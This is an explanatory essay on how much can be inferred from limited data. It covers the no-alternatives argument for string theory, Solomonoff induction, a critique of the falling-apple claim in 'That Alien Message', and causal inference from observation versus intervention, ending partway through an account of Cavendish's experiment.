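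Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival theory depends on factors such as the structure of scientific communities. If nearly all the jobs go to people who work on one theory, few scientists search for rivals, so the absence of known rivals is weak evidence that none exist. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) concludes that physicists should develop more theories, especially where tests are scarce.

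The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk made a more basic objection in *Nature* in December 2014. They accused some theorists of wanting to exempt their work from experimental testing, and warned that this would damage science. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, argues in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, but those assumptions may be false. He accepts that scientists use such arguments to decide what to work on, but thinks that only observation can convincingly establish a theory.

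Dawid answers that the argument does rest on observation, though of scientists and their record more than of strings. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) he concedes that it carries little weight alone. It needs support from a second argument, that earlier theories in the same field without known rivals usually went on to pass their tests. A third argument is that the theory turns out to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. But De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) reject an appeal to a lack of alternatives made on behalf of modified Newtonian dynamics, which changes the law of gravity or motion to do without dark matter.

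Dawid's case is most open to challenge on the track record of similar theories. That record includes the Higgs boson, but it arguably also includes the simplest grand unified theory and supersymmetry at the LHC, which came from the same field and appealed to many of the same people but were not confirmed by experiment. Whether the record is good depends on which theories count as similar, and Dawid has no agreed rule for deciding that.

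The starting probabilities matter too. In the invented example, if we give "no rivals" a probability of 1 per cent instead of 50, the first search raises the probability of H only from 10.7 to 11.4 per cent. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, contends that the argument has a significant effect only if one chooses implausible values for these probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary values are reasonable in a successful field of research. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof cannot persuade anyone who did not already accept this kind of confirmation. The theorem makes the modest demand that a person is not certain that there are infinitely many rivals, but it guarantees only some increase, which could be as small as the one in the example.

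The dispute continues. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) applies the argument to theories of gravity but warns against confusing it with confirmation in the traditional sense. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, calls the dispute over string theory a "forever war". The latest disagreement is over whether the bootstrap results show that string theory has no rivals. The mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing critic, complains in *This Week's Hype* that Cheung and colleagues chose their extra assumptions to favour strings.

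Woit's tone is harsh, but recent technical work supports a milder version of his point. The bootstrap's general requirements allow a region of possible values for the numbers that describe how particles scatter. If string theory sat at a corner of this region, a physicist could hope to single it out by maximizing or minimizing some quantity. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) reports that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude of one major version of string theory lies in the interior, surrounded by other permitted values. That is why the proofs of uniqueness need the extra assumptions. The argument in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* also lacks a complete derivation.

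Dawid argues in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that the case for string theory looks no weaker than it did 25 years ago. He also says that decades of intense work have not come close to a complete formulation of any theory of quantum gravity, including string theory. If so, physicists can't yet say exactly what the theory with no alternatives is.

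## How much can be inferred from very little data?

Einstein had only a few observations that bore directly on general relativity, but he also had two centuries of earlier physics. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a much more capable mind could manage with far less. He claimed that such a mind, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Whether it could learn so much from so little data depends on what it believed beforehand.

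### Why data need a prior

David Hume asked in 1739 why we draw conclusions about things we have not observed. For example, bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. We need some reason to think that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot supply it, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot supply it either, because concluding that the resemblance will continue from the fact that it has held so far assumes what we are trying to establish.

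Probability theory shows where the assumption comes in, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day and has been on for three days. A reasoner who knows nothing about lamps might consider every possible sequence of days equally likely. Two four-day sequences begin with three "on" days, and the lamp is on for the fourth day in only one of them. The probability that it will be on is therefore one half, as it would be after a million "on" days.

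Another reasoner might suppose that the lamp has some fixed chance of being on each day, and consider every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what follows. After k "on" days out of n, the probability that the lamp will be on the next day is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is 4/5 for the lamp. Both reasoners tried to be neutral and saw the same data, but only the second learned anything, because only her prior connected one day with another.

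The "no-free-lunch" theorems of the 1990s, mainly the work of the American mathematician David Wolpert, generalise the first reasoner's predicament. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. Their example is an unknown function f that gives each whole number from 0 to 18 a value in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to know f(0). Sixteen values are still unknown, so 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Exactly 19^15 of them make f(0) equal to 0, and the same number give it each of the other 18 values. If every function was equally probable at the start, each possible value of f(0) still has a probability of 1/19.

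Most people would guess that f(x) = x. But the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits, where "mod 19" means the remainder after dividing by 19, and it makes f(0) equal to 9. The first function looks simpler. The data do not favour it, though, since both functions predict all three observations with certainty and the likelihood ratio is 1.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot teach us to expect simple functions, because the same counting applies to a whole series of problems. Even if someone has learned the complete solution to every earlier problem, each possible solution to the next one occurs equally often among the remaining possibilities. Evolution does not help either, unless the original population was already biased towards suitable functions. Suppose each creature in a population is born to compute one function, and a wrong answer is fatal.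 After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those right. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will live through the fourth day.

The theorems allow one method to be slightly better than another in most circumstances, provided that it is far worse in the rest, as the Santa Fe Institute explains. They also do not show that scientists are wrong to generalise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion that each induction relies on its own local assumption, not on a single principle that nature is uniform. For example, a chemist who expects the next sample of lead to melt at the usual temperature assumes that samples of the same element behave alike, and has good evidence for this from earlier work. Sober's suggestion seems a fair description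 of how science proceeds. But a reasoner that has seen only three frames of video has no earlier work to rely on, so its first prior must come from somewhere else.

### Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. He treated everything a reasoner observes as a string of bits, and hypotheses as computer programs that produce such strings. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favours short programs, but it does not exclude any program.

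Some hypotheses predict each bit with certainty, while others only give it a probability. Let ν stand for any environment, meaning a rule that a computer could use to work out the probability of the next bit from the earlier ones. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(ν), is the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule. Solomonoff's predictor is in essence a weighted sum over all such environments:

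$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν(x) is the probability that environment ν produces the string x. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares ξ for the string followed by 1 with ξ for the string followed by 0. This amounts to applying Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis at once. In the example with 19 values, a program that returns its input is shorter than one that computes the cubic, at least in any ordinary programming language, so the reasoner would favour f(0) = 0.

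In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor makes only a limited amount of error. If the data really come from a computable environment μ, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The brackets contain the difference between the predictor's probability of a 1 at step t and the true probability, both given all earlier bits. The formula squares this difference, averages it over the strings that μ might produce, and sums the results over all steps.

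The proof is short. The sum that defines ξ includes the true environment, so for every string x

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

However long the string gets, the evidence can therefore never favour the true environment over the predictor by more than K(μ) bits. Whenever the predictor's probability for the next bit differs from the true one by d, the evidence for the true environment is expected to grow by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits. The expected sum of the squared errors is thus at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times K(μ). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a figure twice as large because it counts the errors for both possible values of the next bit.

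If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, even for an endless sequence. Giving a probability of one half to something that was certain to happen adds 0.25 to the total, so in a fully predictable environment the reasoner can do this fewer than 1,400 times. This guarantee covers every computable environment, and nobody has to specify in advance which one is real.

However, the guarantee is about prediction, so if two environments predict the same data equally well, the reasoner may never find out which is real. K also depends on the programming language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, which matters little for a long string but may determine the result for a short one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that someone who chooses the language freely can make Solomonoff's prior favour any strings of a given length. They recommend a language that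 gives the reasoner access to all the information it already has. For example, someone with a library can specify *Hamlet* in three words instead of writing out the whole text. This choice is sensible, but it means that earlier observations, including other people's, contribute to the conclusion.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The predictor depends on the output of every program, and some programs run for ever without printing another bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimates would approach the right values, but it could never determine how close they were. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov complexity is likewise computable only in the limit.

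The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 work implies that a cleverer program could not match the guarantee either. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can define an environment that outputs 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and outputs 1 otherwise. A computer can run this environment too, because it only has to run the predictor and do the opposite. The predictor's error is at least one half at every step, so its total squared error grows without limit.

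Real reasoners can therefore only approximate the ideal, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much of the guarantee they lose. Suppose that a predictor loses only η bits to the ideal one on average, where the average weights each environment by the prior. Its total error in a particular environment can still be of the order of

$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

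If η is 0.01 and K(μ) is only 20 bits, the second term is about 10,000, while the ideal predictor's total error is less than 7. Li and Teng also show that the extra error, averaged over environments, is of the order of η. An approximation can therefore do very well on average but fail badly in an environment that the prior gives little weight, which includes any complicated one.

### What the physicists learn in "That Alien Message"

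Yudkowsky's story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change brightness, about one star per second, and people read each brightening or dimming as a bit. After about seven weeks the changes stop, and people have 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

Each group of 32 bits in the data resembles the next, and the pattern roughly repeats from the 16,385th bit. This suggests a grid with 256 rows of 512 cells, where each cell contains four 8-bit numbers, like a picture in four colours. But neighbouring cells in a row are more alike than neighbouring cells in a column, which would be odd in an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, two models remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, in which three of the dimensions differ from the other two, or it may be a state of a cellular automaton, like Conway's Game of Life. Researchers guard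 against fitting their models to accidents by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and then testing the students' models on the other 224.

Ten years later, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The physicists then try to find the laws of motion. They can work out velocities from two grids and accelerations from three, and they have to revise their equations substantially when the third arrives. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

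Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, a new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. He is right that this limit is far higher than people assume, since 4,194,304 bits could in principle pick out one of 2^4,194,304 equally likely hypotheses. He also seems right that scientists fall far short of the limit, because they examine few hypotheses and overlook most of the small correlations in their data.

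The story is not evidence that so few grids would be enough, because its author decided which model would be right. Its physicists also start out knowing a lot of mathematics and physics, yet after two grids their equations are still too incomplete to "make a universe".

Yudkowsky then claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind that reasons by Bayes' rule and is far more capable than any human, would have invented general relativity by the third frame of the falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", compared with Newton's mechanics, but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

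This could mean only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses (the weak reading), or that the frames would lead it to consider the theory probable (the strong reading). A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued against the strong reading in 2023. He took the passage to mean that three frames would make Newton's theory of gravity highly probable, and that one picture of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He acknowledged other interpretations, and Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious. But taken literally, the weak reading means very little, because Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees anything. The frames matter only if they at least move general relativity up the list.

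### Working through the apple

Suppose that a webcam takes 30 frames a second and that somebody drops the apple just as it takes the first. By the second frame the apple has fallen 5.4 millimetres, and by the third 21.8. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the distances fallen and Δt is the time between frames, a constant acceleration must equal

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{(\Delta t)^2} \approx 9.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

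But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the superintelligence would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. It also has to measure in pixels and frames rather than metres and seconds. If a pixel covers one millimetre, the apple's acceleration is about 11 pixels per frame per frame. If the superintelligence can locate the apple to within half a pixel in each frame, that figure could be wrong by as much as 2.

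We cannot tell from the number why the apple falls. Titotal lists several possible causes: the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate downwards by nature. The spaceship case is the same as Einstein's accelerating box.

In Newton's theory, the acceleration comes from the mass M of an unseen planet and the distance R to its centre:

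$$a = \frac{GM}{R^2}$$

A planet with a quarter of the Earth's mass and half its radius would produce the same acceleration. To check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the superintelligence would have to compare the acceleration at different distances, but near the ground, one metre of height changes it by only about three parts in ten million. An inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point weakens in that way. This is a fair reason to give the law a high prior, but the frames contain no evidence for it.

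Titotal also considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. Newton's theory gives the force between them as

$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ N}$$

Titotal rounds this to 2 × 10^−12 newtons, but then gives the acceleration as 2 × 10^−12 metres per second squared, as if each apple weighed a kilogram. Dividing the unrounded force by 0.1 kilograms gives about 2.7 × 10^−11. With no other forces acting on them, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days he states. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms, while titotal gives the width of one atom.

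His point still holds after these corrections. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is several hundred thousand times smaller than a one-millimetre pixel, and during the three frames each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is several billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus that isolated this kind of attraction in order to measure it.

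Two apples falling side by side are evidence against a strong attraction between apples, but titotal goes too far when he says they are evidence against Newton's theory. With a very small G and a very large planet, that theory predicts exactly what the video shows.

The difference between Newton's theory and general relativity is smaller still. At 5 metres per second, which the apple reaches after falling about 1.3 metres, the relativistic correction to its motion is of the order of

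$$\frac{v^2}{c^2} = \left(\frac{5}{3 \times 10^8}\right)^2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-16}$$

Over the whole fall this amounts to less than the width of a proton. The Earth's gravity has a larger effect on time, slowing clocks at the surface by about seven parts in ten billion compared with clocks far away. But it slows the apple and the camera together, so the frames do not show it. The two theories give practically the same probability to every pixel, so the frames provide almost no evidence for either over the other.

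The bent blade of grass does no better. The shape of a blade that bends under its own weight depends on gravity only through the single number

$$B = \frac{\rho A g L^3}{E I}$$

where ρ is the blade's density, A the area of its cross-section and L its length. E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling both the gravity and the stiffness leaves the shape of the blade exactly the same. A superintelligence that does not know how stiff or dense grass is cannot work out the strength of gravity from a picture of it, let alone the correct theory.

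### Can simplicity make up for missing evidence?

If the frames cannot separate the theories, their relative probabilities depend entirely on the prior. With Solomonoff's prior, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{relativity})}{P(\text{Newton})} = 2^{K(\text{Newton}) - K(\text{relativity})}$$

If general relativity takes 50 more bits to specify, the odds against it are about 10^15 to 1, and they remain the same after the third frame.

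Titotal thinks that Newton's theory is clearly simpler than Einstein's, and that a simulation of a falling apple would be simpler still if it used neither and just made things accelerate downwards. His critics reply that he confuses the simplicity of equations with the ease of computing their consequences. Solomonoff's prior gives less weight to longer programs, however slowly they run. A short program could solve Einstein's equations by brute force on an extremely fine grid, although it might take longer than the age of the universe. The critics are right that a theory doesn't get a low prior just because it takes a lot of computation. But the program must still include a method of solving the equations, and that method probably takes more code for Einstein's equations than for Newton's.

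Some critics also think that relativity may be simple for a mind fluent in its mathematics. In the usual notation, Einstein's equations are

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

with the curvature of space and time on the left and the energy and momentum of matter on the right. This looks about as short as Newton's law, although each symbol stands for a long definition. Newton's law also needs definitions, of flat space and universal time, which people forget to count because they learned them early. This reply has some force. Nobody has shown that Newton's theory is shorter in every reasonable language, and a reasoner that already accepted special relativity would find Newton's instantaneous gravity awkward. But special relativity itself came from experiments with light and electricity. Without them, a flat space with a universal time looks like the more economical assumption.

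Solomonoff's prior makes the unseen planet less implausible than titotal suggests. He objects that the planet must have about 10^25 times the mass of anything in the picture, but the prior penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and "10^25" is short to write. The planet is at a disadvantage because specifying it takes some extra bits and does not improve the predictions for these frames. Just ten unnecessary bits would put the hypothesis behind its rival by about 1,000 to 1.

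titotal also objects that successive frames are highly correlated. Once a reasoner has worked out the acceleration from 20 frames, the twenty-first contains little new information. He compares this with photographing a dark room with the lens cap on, where a better camera would not help. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he says the same about repetitive messages and his fifth grid contains almost no surprises. The objection shows why the size of a file is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from it. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, come to about 22 million bits. Many of those bits are repetition, and many others are random sensor noise, which no program can compress and which reveals almost nothing about gravity.

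But real images contain much more than the apple's path, and Yudkowsky's defenders rely mostly on this extra detail. A superintelligence could use the shadows to work out where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple to study how light bends. Coloured fringes at the edges of objects could show that the lens bends some colours more than others. If the superintelligence could reconstruct the spectrum of sunlight, it might find clues to quantum mechanics, as physicists did around 1900.

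Some of this seems plausible. Shading and perspective probably contain enough information for a very capable reasoner to infer a three-dimensional scene, and titotal himself allows that two images of a slightly rotated apple might be enough. But a webcam records only the total red, green and blue light at each pixel, and many different spectra produce the same three totals. The frames also contain hardly any information about the speed of light, and the camera averages away the effects that relativity describes. Light crosses a metre in about 3.3 nanoseconds, while the frames are 33 milliseconds apart, ten million times as long.

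At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who inferred general relativity from the pictures would have reached a true conclusion about our universe without any evidence for it in the pictures.

Defenders answer that Yudkowsky was writing about a real apple, and that a real photograph may contain traces of physics that a rendering lacks. They add that somebody had to make the picture, so the true laws must allow intelligent beings and cameras. That excludes some hypotheses, as in the earlier argument about universes without reasoners. But the superintelligence does not know whether it has a photograph or a rendering, so it must give some probability to each. Even if it assumes a photograph, it has to find details that distinguish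 general relativity from its rivals, and no one has identified any in such a picture.

### The camera, the planet and the apple

The laws of physics are short, and this can make it seem that a reasoner needs little data to find them. But K(μ) in Solomonoff's theorem is the length of a program that generates the data the reasoner actually receives, which here means pixels. The laws alone do not generate pixels. The program also has to specify a planet with apples on it, an apple in mid-air, and a camera pointing at it. Finally it needs bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that links the state of the world to what the observer's sensors record. These would describe how light from the apple passes through the lens and the colour filters, and in what order the camera writes out the numbers. Roughly,

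$$K(\mu) \approx K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{scene}) + K(\text{bridge rules})$$

and the laws may well be the smallest term.

The true laws have to compete with programs that describe the picture directly. One such program might describe a round patch of red pixels that moves down a green and blue background by 5 pixels and then by 16. This program is short, even though it includes no atoms, planet or camera and is false as an account of the world.

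We can compare the two programs by adding the length of each to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the picture program is 3,000 bits long, and the physics program is 50,000 bits long but saves 1,000 bits of corrections per frame because it predicts the shading better. After three frames the physics program has saved 3,000 bits, but it is 47,000 bits longer, so its total is 44,000 bits higher and the odds against it are 2^44,000 to 1. It draws level after 47 frames if each new frame is as informative as the first. If the frames were nearly identical, it would take many more. If they showed varied scenes, it might take fewer, because the same laws would help to explain every scene, while the picture program would need a new description for each.

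Nobody knows how long the hypothesis would be. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders guess that the fundamental laws would fit into less than a kilobyte and the rest of the hypothesis into about a megabyte, which is less than the data in three frames. They may be right, but the hypothesis must also save more bits in describing the data than its extra length adds, and the data that remain after compression must depend on the laws in a way that a shorter hypothesis cannot reproduce.

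Because of the bridge rules, three frames might not be enough to favour any deep physical theory over a compact description of moving colours. This problem is not particular to general relativity. Newton's theory needs almost the same camera, planet and apple, so most of these terms cancel when a reasoner compares the two theories. The reasoner still cannot use the frames to distinguish between them, because both predict the same pixels.

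So the strong reading is almost certainly wrong. Three frames of a falling apple would not make either general relativity or Newton's inverse-square law probable unless that theory was already probable. This holds however intelligent the reasoner is. More intelligence would help it think of hypotheses and work out what they imply, but would not let it use the data to choose between two hypotheses that predict the same data.

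The weak reading is defensible but less remarkable than it sounds. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner would include general relativity among its hypotheses before seeing any frames. A physically possible superintelligence would have to choose which theories to consider, since there are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits. It might well explore curved spaces, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1854 without observing any, and a picture of something accelerating might prompt it to apply them to motion. But the theory would then come mostly from its mathematics. Its 22 million bits of video would give it less reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's than astronomers got from one number, the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's orbital precession that Newton's theory left unexplained.

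## Is watching enough, or must one intervene?

Two hypotheses can predict the same data for everything a passive observer will ever record, but different results when someone intervenes. Intervening may therefore tell them apart.

Suppose that a variable X follows the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the average.) Suppose also that X causes Y:

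$$Y = X + N$$

where N is Gaussian noise, independent of X, with average 0 and variance 1. Y then has a variance of 2, and the covariance of X and Y, which here is the average of their product, is 1. Now suppose instead that Y causes X. Let Y be Gaussian with average 0 and variance 2, and let

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + N'$$

where N′ is independent of Y and has average 0 and variance ½. The variance of X is ¼ × 2 + ½ = 1, and the covariance is ½ × 2 = 1, exactly as before. In both cases X and Y are jointly Gaussian, so these numbers determine the probability of every combination of values. The two models therefore predict the same data, and a million recorded pairs supply zero bits of evidence about which is true.

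Setting one of the variables from outside separates them.

| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y in cases where X happens to be near 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average Y after somebody sets X to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average X in cases where Y happens to be near 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average X after somebody sets Y to 2 | 0 | 1 |

If X causes Y, each trial in which an experimenter sets X to 2 and records Y gives an average of about 1.6 bits of evidence for the true model. A dozen trials give about 19 bits, or odds of roughly 500,000 to 1. An unseen variable that drives both X and Y could also produce the same passive data, but then setting either one would not change the other.

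### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one variable indicates about another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers what would happen if somebody set a variable X to a value x, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone without the aspirin.

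*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented example to show how much the results of observing and intervening can differ. A quarter of the patients with a disease have a natural resistance to it. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who took it were those it helps.

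A relative might ask whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug. In this example the chance is about 2 per cent. No experiment could measure that chance directly, because nobody can go back and give the same patient the drug.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, in which each variable has a rule that computes it from other variables and random background factors. For almost any such model, complete data at one level leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

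Experiments can sometimes reveal everything about what would have happened had things been different, as when X is a coin toss and Y always copies X. But passive data alone never determine what an intervention would do. Whenever the variables depend on one another, a model in which one hidden factor drives all of them can reproduce the passive data perfectly, and in that model setting one variable never affects another.

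The theorem allows passive data to answer a causal question, but only with an assumption from somewhere else. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, compare it to the no-free-lunch theorems. The comparison is apt because a correlation can't show what an action would do without an assumption about how causes work, just as the lamp's past can't show its future without a suitable prior.

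### What assumptions can buy

One useful assumption is a causal graph, a drawing with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose the hospital knows that resistance influences who gets the drug only through blood pressure. It can then compare patients with the same blood pressure and weight each group by its share z of the population:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

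In the example, 23.75 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. All of them survive with the drug and 70 per cent without it. Among the rest, about 1.6 per cent survive with it and 30.7 per cent without it. The formula gives

$$0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.016 \approx 0.25$$

for treating everyone and

$$0.2375 \times 0.70 + 0.7625 \times 0.307 \approx 0.40$$

for treating no one, which are the correct answers. Nobody had to run a trial. But if doctors had also recognised resistance in some other way, perhaps from how the patient looked, the formula would have given wrong answers, and nothing in these three columns of records need have revealed the mistake. As Pearl points out for a graph of this kind, the data can neither confirm nor refute its assumptions.

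Another possible assumption is that the effect is computed from the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that, for two variables, a straight-line relation of this kind can fit equally well in both directions only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. For example, let X be the roll of one die and Y the sum of X and another roll. Whatever X is, Y − X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. In the other direction, the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 7, X can be anything from 1 to 6, but if Y is 12, X must be 6. So no rule of the form "X equals something computed from Y, plus independent noise" fits the data. Curved relations between cause and effect also usually fit in only one direction.

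This works less well on real data. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 pairs of variables with known causal directions, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods they tried, which relies on independent noise, got the direction right in 63 ± 10 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method also assumed that no pair had a hidden common cause. Anyone who knows what altitude is can do better on that pair, because heating a weather station does not change its altitude, but this knowledge comes from outside the data.

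With three or more variables, passive data can reveal the direction of some causal links without any assumption about the shape of the noise. For example, a flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, finding that the battery is fine makes a broken starter more likely. If there are no hidden causes and every causal link leaves a correlation, this pattern occurs only when the two faults are causes of the failure to start rather than effects of it.

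### How many experiments?

A scientist who can intervene still has to decide how often. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments it takes to find every direct causal link among N variables. In their experiments, the scientist randomises some of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and watches the rest. If the scientist can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case nothing less will do. If the scientist can independently randomise as many as she likes at once, the number is

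$$\log_2(N) + 1$$

when N is a power of 2, and log₂(N) rounded up otherwise. For eight variables that means four experiments instead of seven.

The scientist needs fewer experiments because each one divides the variables in half. She numbers the eight variables from 000 to 111 in binary. In the first experiment she randomises the four whose first digit is 1, in the second the four whose second digit is 1, and in the third the four whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment she randomises one of them and only watches the other. This shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other.

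The scientist has randomised variable 111 in every experiment, so she has not yet seen what affects it. She therefore finishes by watching all eight variables without randomising any. If 110 and 111 are directly linked in those data, and randomising 111 did not affect 110, then 110 must affect 111. With only seven variables, she can leave the number 111 unused, and three experiments are enough. With 1,000 variables, she needs 10 experiments instead of 999. If she can randomise at most two variables at a time, she still needs only five experiments for eight variables instead of seven.

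These figures apply when there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias. Selection bias arises when the way data are collected depends on the variables, as when a mechanic sees only cars that will not start. Each experiment must also yield enough data to show exactly which variables depend on which, so "four experiments" may mean thousands of measurements. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments or 2 log₂(N) combined ones always suffice, which in this case would be eight single-variable experiments or six combined ones.

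Causal links in real systems may be easier to work out than in the worst case. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers scientists who randomise one variable per experiment, chosen by chance, and allows for some hidden causes. If each pair of variables has a fixed chance of a direct link, the expected share of links whose direction the scientists get wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of variables. In sparser networks the share need not fall to zero, but it becomes more predictable as the network grows. The scientists still randomise a fixed fraction of the variables, so the number of experiments grows with N.

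Choosing experiments well can help more than running many. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) list all the models that fit the passive data, run an intervention on which those models disagree, and cross off the models that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining models agree on every permitted intervention. If the permitted interventions divide the models into C groups and each experiment has two possible outcomes, any method needs at least log₂(C) experiments in the worst case, because each result can at best halve the number of remaining groups.

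Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on neural networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but after edits to a single digit, their answers did not match its shape 26 per cent of the time. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to establish what a network was responding to, provided the correct explanation was among the candidates tested. If it was not, the method could produce a false match. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69 per cent of these false matches in one test.

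### Cavendish's lead balls

Henry Cavendish's measurement of gravity in 1797 and 1798 shows what physicists can achieve by setting a variable themselves. He hung a wooden rod about 1.8 metres long from a thin wire, with a lead ball of about 0.7 kilograms at each end. Near each ball he placed a lead sphere of about 158 kilograms. Each sphere pulled its neighbouring ball sideways with a force of roughly 1.5 × 10^−7 newtons, about one fifty-millionth of the ball's weight. The rod turned until the twist in the wire balanced the pull.

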